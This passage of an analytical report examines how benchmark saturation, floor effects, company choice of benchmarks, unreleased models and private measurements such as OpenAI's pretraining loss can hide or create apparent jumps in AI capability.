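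Another check is to change the questions. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original versions and 68.0% after changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of each drop may be due to the new versions being harder, so comparing the models is more informative than looking at either drop alone. The two models fell by similar amounts, and the gap between them narrowed only from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

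Neither check is possible for old models that nobody can run any more, but their published scores may still help. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. If newer models do much better on one benchmark than their results on a similar one would suggest, possible causes include leakage and deliberate training for that kind of task.

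Keeping the test questions private makes leaks less likely, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that leaks are only one way a score can become inflated. Scores also depend on the harness and on how much effort the testers put into getting the best performance from the model. A jump on a private benchmark therefore needs the same check of its test setup as a jump on a public one.

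## Abilities and periods that the collections do not record

Even with every missing paper added and every date corrected, the collections would still omit progress that no benchmark measured or that a company did not disclose. Some of these gaps hide jumps, and others make steady progress look sudden.

### Benchmarks that are full

Once the record on a benchmark is 98%, even a much better model can raise it by only two points. Benchmarks whose top scores are near the maximum therefore hide jumps in ability, and many benchmarks have reached that point. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined 60 widely used text benchmarks, which ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years. It calls a benchmark saturated when scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest anyone has observed.

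To measure this, the study takes the five best models on each benchmark and calculates

saturation = e^(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The result is near 1 when the gap could easily be chance and near 0 when the models are clearly apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation.

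That figure depends on how the study estimates chance. In calculating the standard error, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the comparison. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a test with 400 questions. The study counts these as 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 9.5 points for the gap and a saturation of 0.84. With all 400, the standard error would be about 2 points and the saturation 0.03. Using the full number of questions would leave the benchmarks in much the same order, but fewer would count as saturated.

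The formula also does not depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all score about 3% would count as saturated, so the 29 may include some that are too hard rather than too easy.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the increase with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data hidden made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample contains only four private benchmarks, and another version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* counts eight. With so few, the result suggests only that hiding the test data does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay unsaturated for long.

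Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of the study's examples, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after long use. The researchers warn that differences in age may explain part of this difference. Expert design doesn't prevent saturation indefinitely, since GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series. Tests with more questions were also less saturated, but this is partly an effect of the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error.

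A count of jumps per year should include each trajectory only until its benchmark saturates, because no jump can appear in the scores after that. If a benchmark saturated in 2023, counting 2024 and 2025 as years without a jump would lower the estimated rate.

### A benchmark that lasted fourteen months

Scores on some benchmarks approach the maximum so quickly that there is almost no trend before the jump. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

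The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found faults in about two-fifths of the original problems. But the faults explain little of the rise. Even if every problem the 2025 model solved was sound, its score of 5% on the whole set would be only 8% or 9% on the sound problems.

A rise of more than 90 points in fourteen months sounds like an enormous jump. Whether the formula finds one depends on the records in between. The next table gives two invented histories, each with a single intermediate record:

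| Intermediate record | Final record early by, in percentage points | Final record early by, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in January 2026 | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 8% in July 2026 | 30 years | 12 years |

The real trajectory may contain more records than this, but they all fall within fourteen months, so the past rate of progress is still measured over a very short period. If the record had risen steadily, the whole rise would have equalled fourteen months of progress, and a count with a two-year threshold would have found nothing. Tier 4 scores from after its launch also cannot show whether mathematical ability was improving more slowly before July 2025. Testing older models could extend the trajectory backwards, but many of them would probably score close to zero.

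### Tests that every system fails

A score of 0% can cover a wide range of ability. Suppose a test has 50 equally hard problems, and the log-odds that the best model solves any one of them rise by exactly 1 every year:

| Year | Chance of solving each problem | Problems solved (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 2 |
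| 6 | 11.9% | 6 |

Although progress is perfectly steady, the result in year 6 appears nine years early when measured in percentage points. It still appears 2.2 years early in log-odds, calculated after adding half a question to the counts of right and wrong answers. The long run of zeros makes earlier progress look much slower than it was. Starting the trajectory in year 4, when the model first solves a problem, reduces the false discontinuity in log-odds to about one year.

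The floor can also hide a real jump. If the model's ability had risen from its year 0 level to its year 3 level in a few weeks, its score would have stayed at zero.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that a benchmark on which all the best models do badly can start to separate them again after a major change, such as the arrival of reasoning models or models that use tools. A sharp rise from near zero then might reflect a sudden gain in ability, or a long, gradual gain that the benchmark was too hard to detect earlier. Results on an easier test of the same skill can help to show which.

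METR's time horizon avoids much of the problem by including very short tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them around three hours.

The time horizon can still create false jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through part of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration that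 year.

Strong models are also difficult to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Subjects with few or no benchmarks

Ott and colleagues analysed only vision and language, so their results leave out other fields in Papers with Code, such as audio. Some abilities have no benchmarks. In a separate study, the same team compared the tasks that clinicians wanted AI to automate with the available clinical benchmarks. The team found no benchmarks for the work clinicians most urgently wanted help with, such as documentation and administration, so no count from these data would have shown a sudden improvement in AI's ability to write medical notes.

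The collections certainly miss some jumps in subjects they don't cover, but it is unknown how adding those subjects would change the share of records that are jumps. The share would rise if the missing subjects had jumps more often than the recorded ones, and fall if they improved more gradually. The study of office tasks by Mertens and colleagues suggests gradual improvement, but it covers only text-based work.

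Mathematics and programming have plenty of benchmarks because a program can grade thousands of answers with little effort, by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against a set of tests. Grading a treatment plan or a legal argument usually takes an expert, and two experts may disagree.

Easy checking also helps companies to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick way to recognise success. A better training method is therefore likely to bring its largest gains on the kinds of task that already have the most benchmarks. A count dominated by mathematics and programming would then overstate how often AI improves suddenly at work in general. The lack of acceleration on Epoch AI's WeirdML index offers some support for this.

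Easily checked scores can exaggerate progress even within programming. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A jump in the number of tests passed could therefore be larger than the jump in usable code.

One alternative is to count achievements outside benchmarks. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have checked whether discoveries with known dates in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are accelerating. These counts have no maximum score, but they also depend on how many people are searching and what they choose to publish.

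### Benchmarks that companies choose

AI companies also choose which benchmarks to highlight when they announce their models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one company's announcements, and 39% in only one release. Only a few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025. Many of the others supposedly tested knowledge or reasoning in general but consisted mostly of science and mathematics questions.

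A benchmark that appears in only one release rarely has results from enough dates to show a jump, unless outsiders also use it. A benchmark that only one company uses can mislead, because a rival's model might already have reached the same score without anyone publishing it.

Companies can also choose which results to highlight after seeing them. Suppose a company tests a new model on 20 benchmarks and publicises the five largest gains. If the gains are independent and vary as much as the noise in Erdil and Sevilla's model, those five will typically be more than three times as large as the median gain. A count of jumps based on announcements would be too high, even if every published score were correct.

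This is still possible even though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found only a small difference between benchmarks that companies had cited and others. That difference concerns average performance, while a count of jumps depends on the largest gains.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) shows how narrow the choice of benchmarks can be. It checked which of 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. At least seven of the releases used MMLU, an older exam of general knowledge. Companies that tested for social bias used BBQ, either alone or with one other benchmark. The results of a search for sudden changes in bias would therefore depend almost entirely on BBQ's peculiarities.

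### Models that stay private

Public collections contain only models that outsiders can test or that companies choose to describe. If a company builds a model three years ahead of the trend but releases it six months later, it will appear only two and a half years ahead in the public record. If the company improves the model several times before releasing it, outsiders may see one sudden jump instead of several small steps.

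Even evaluators with access to private models may be unable to publish what they learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the scores that METR could publish for internal models. Two of these models had the same dates as public models, and their scores differed from the public ones by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on METR's trend. The author suspects that each pair came from the same underlying model. If so, the comparison is of little use for estimating how far ahead an entirely new internal model might be.

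The Epoch Capabilities Index deliberately leaves out some public systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes from its data systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as many of the agents built for SWE-bench Verified, because they rarely have scores on other benchmarks and could distort estimates of general capability. This makes sense for an index, but a jump by a specialised system will not appear in it.

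### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Companies also keep measurements private, and OpenAI recently published one that shows a change of pace. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

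On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The figures measure how well the models predict part of OpenAI's own code. He wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish them because they would show competitors where it stood. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

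*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

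Public benchmark data had not shown this change. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own capability index. The highest score on Epoch's index rose somewhat faster than its trend in the year to November 2026, but far less than seven times as fast.

Loss captures only part of what makes a model capable, so the benchmarks did not necessarily miss a sevenfold acceleration in ability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but benchmark-based capability scores of 127 and 149. The trend on Epoch's index since 2024 is 15.5 points a year, so that difference equals about 17 months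 of progress.

In an informal note, METR's researchers offer a related hypothesis for the missing break. They propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for example to reason for longer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up after a slow period. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model of about March 2026. The figures fit this well, because METR's line falls by only about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The new rate therefore looks fast partly because the old one was so slow.

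Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

If OpenAI was catching up, a trajectory of record scores could easily have failed to show it, because rivals would have kept setting records while OpenAI's pretraining stalled. Something similar may have happened before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued into 2026, nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores on Epoch's index separately. On this reading, the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The data for individual companies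 are sparse, but separate trajectories can show a change of pace at a company behind the leader.

Loss could still give forecasters an earlier warning than benchmarks do. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has no fixed maximum score like a benchmark's 100%. But outsiders can use it only if companies publish it regularly, preferably measured on the same text. Kaplan notes that they rarely share such data.

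| Gap | Effect on a count of jumps | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmarks | Hides jumps | End the trajectory at saturation and continue on a harder benchmark |
| Benchmarks that fill within months | Can hide or create jumps | Test older models and publish every intermediate record |
| Scores near zero | Hides jumps at first, then can create false ones | Add easier tasks, or start the trajectory when scores are clearly above zero |
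| Subjects without benchmarks | Hides jumps, with an unknown effect on their share of records | Create benchmarks for neglected work and report each subject separately |
| Too many easily checked tasks | Probably overstates jumps in AI's work as a whole | Separate mathematics and programming from other subjects, and use expert grading |
| Benchmarks chosen by companies | Mostly creates or exaggerates jumps | Choose the benchmarks before a model's release and have outsiders run them |
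| Unreleased models | Shrinks some jumps and merges small steps into larger ones | Give outside evaluators access and let them publish dated scores |
| Private measurements | Can hide changes of pace | Publish pretraining loss on shared text |
| Progress by companies behind the leader | Hides jumps and changes of pace that set no record | Keep a separate trajectory for each company |
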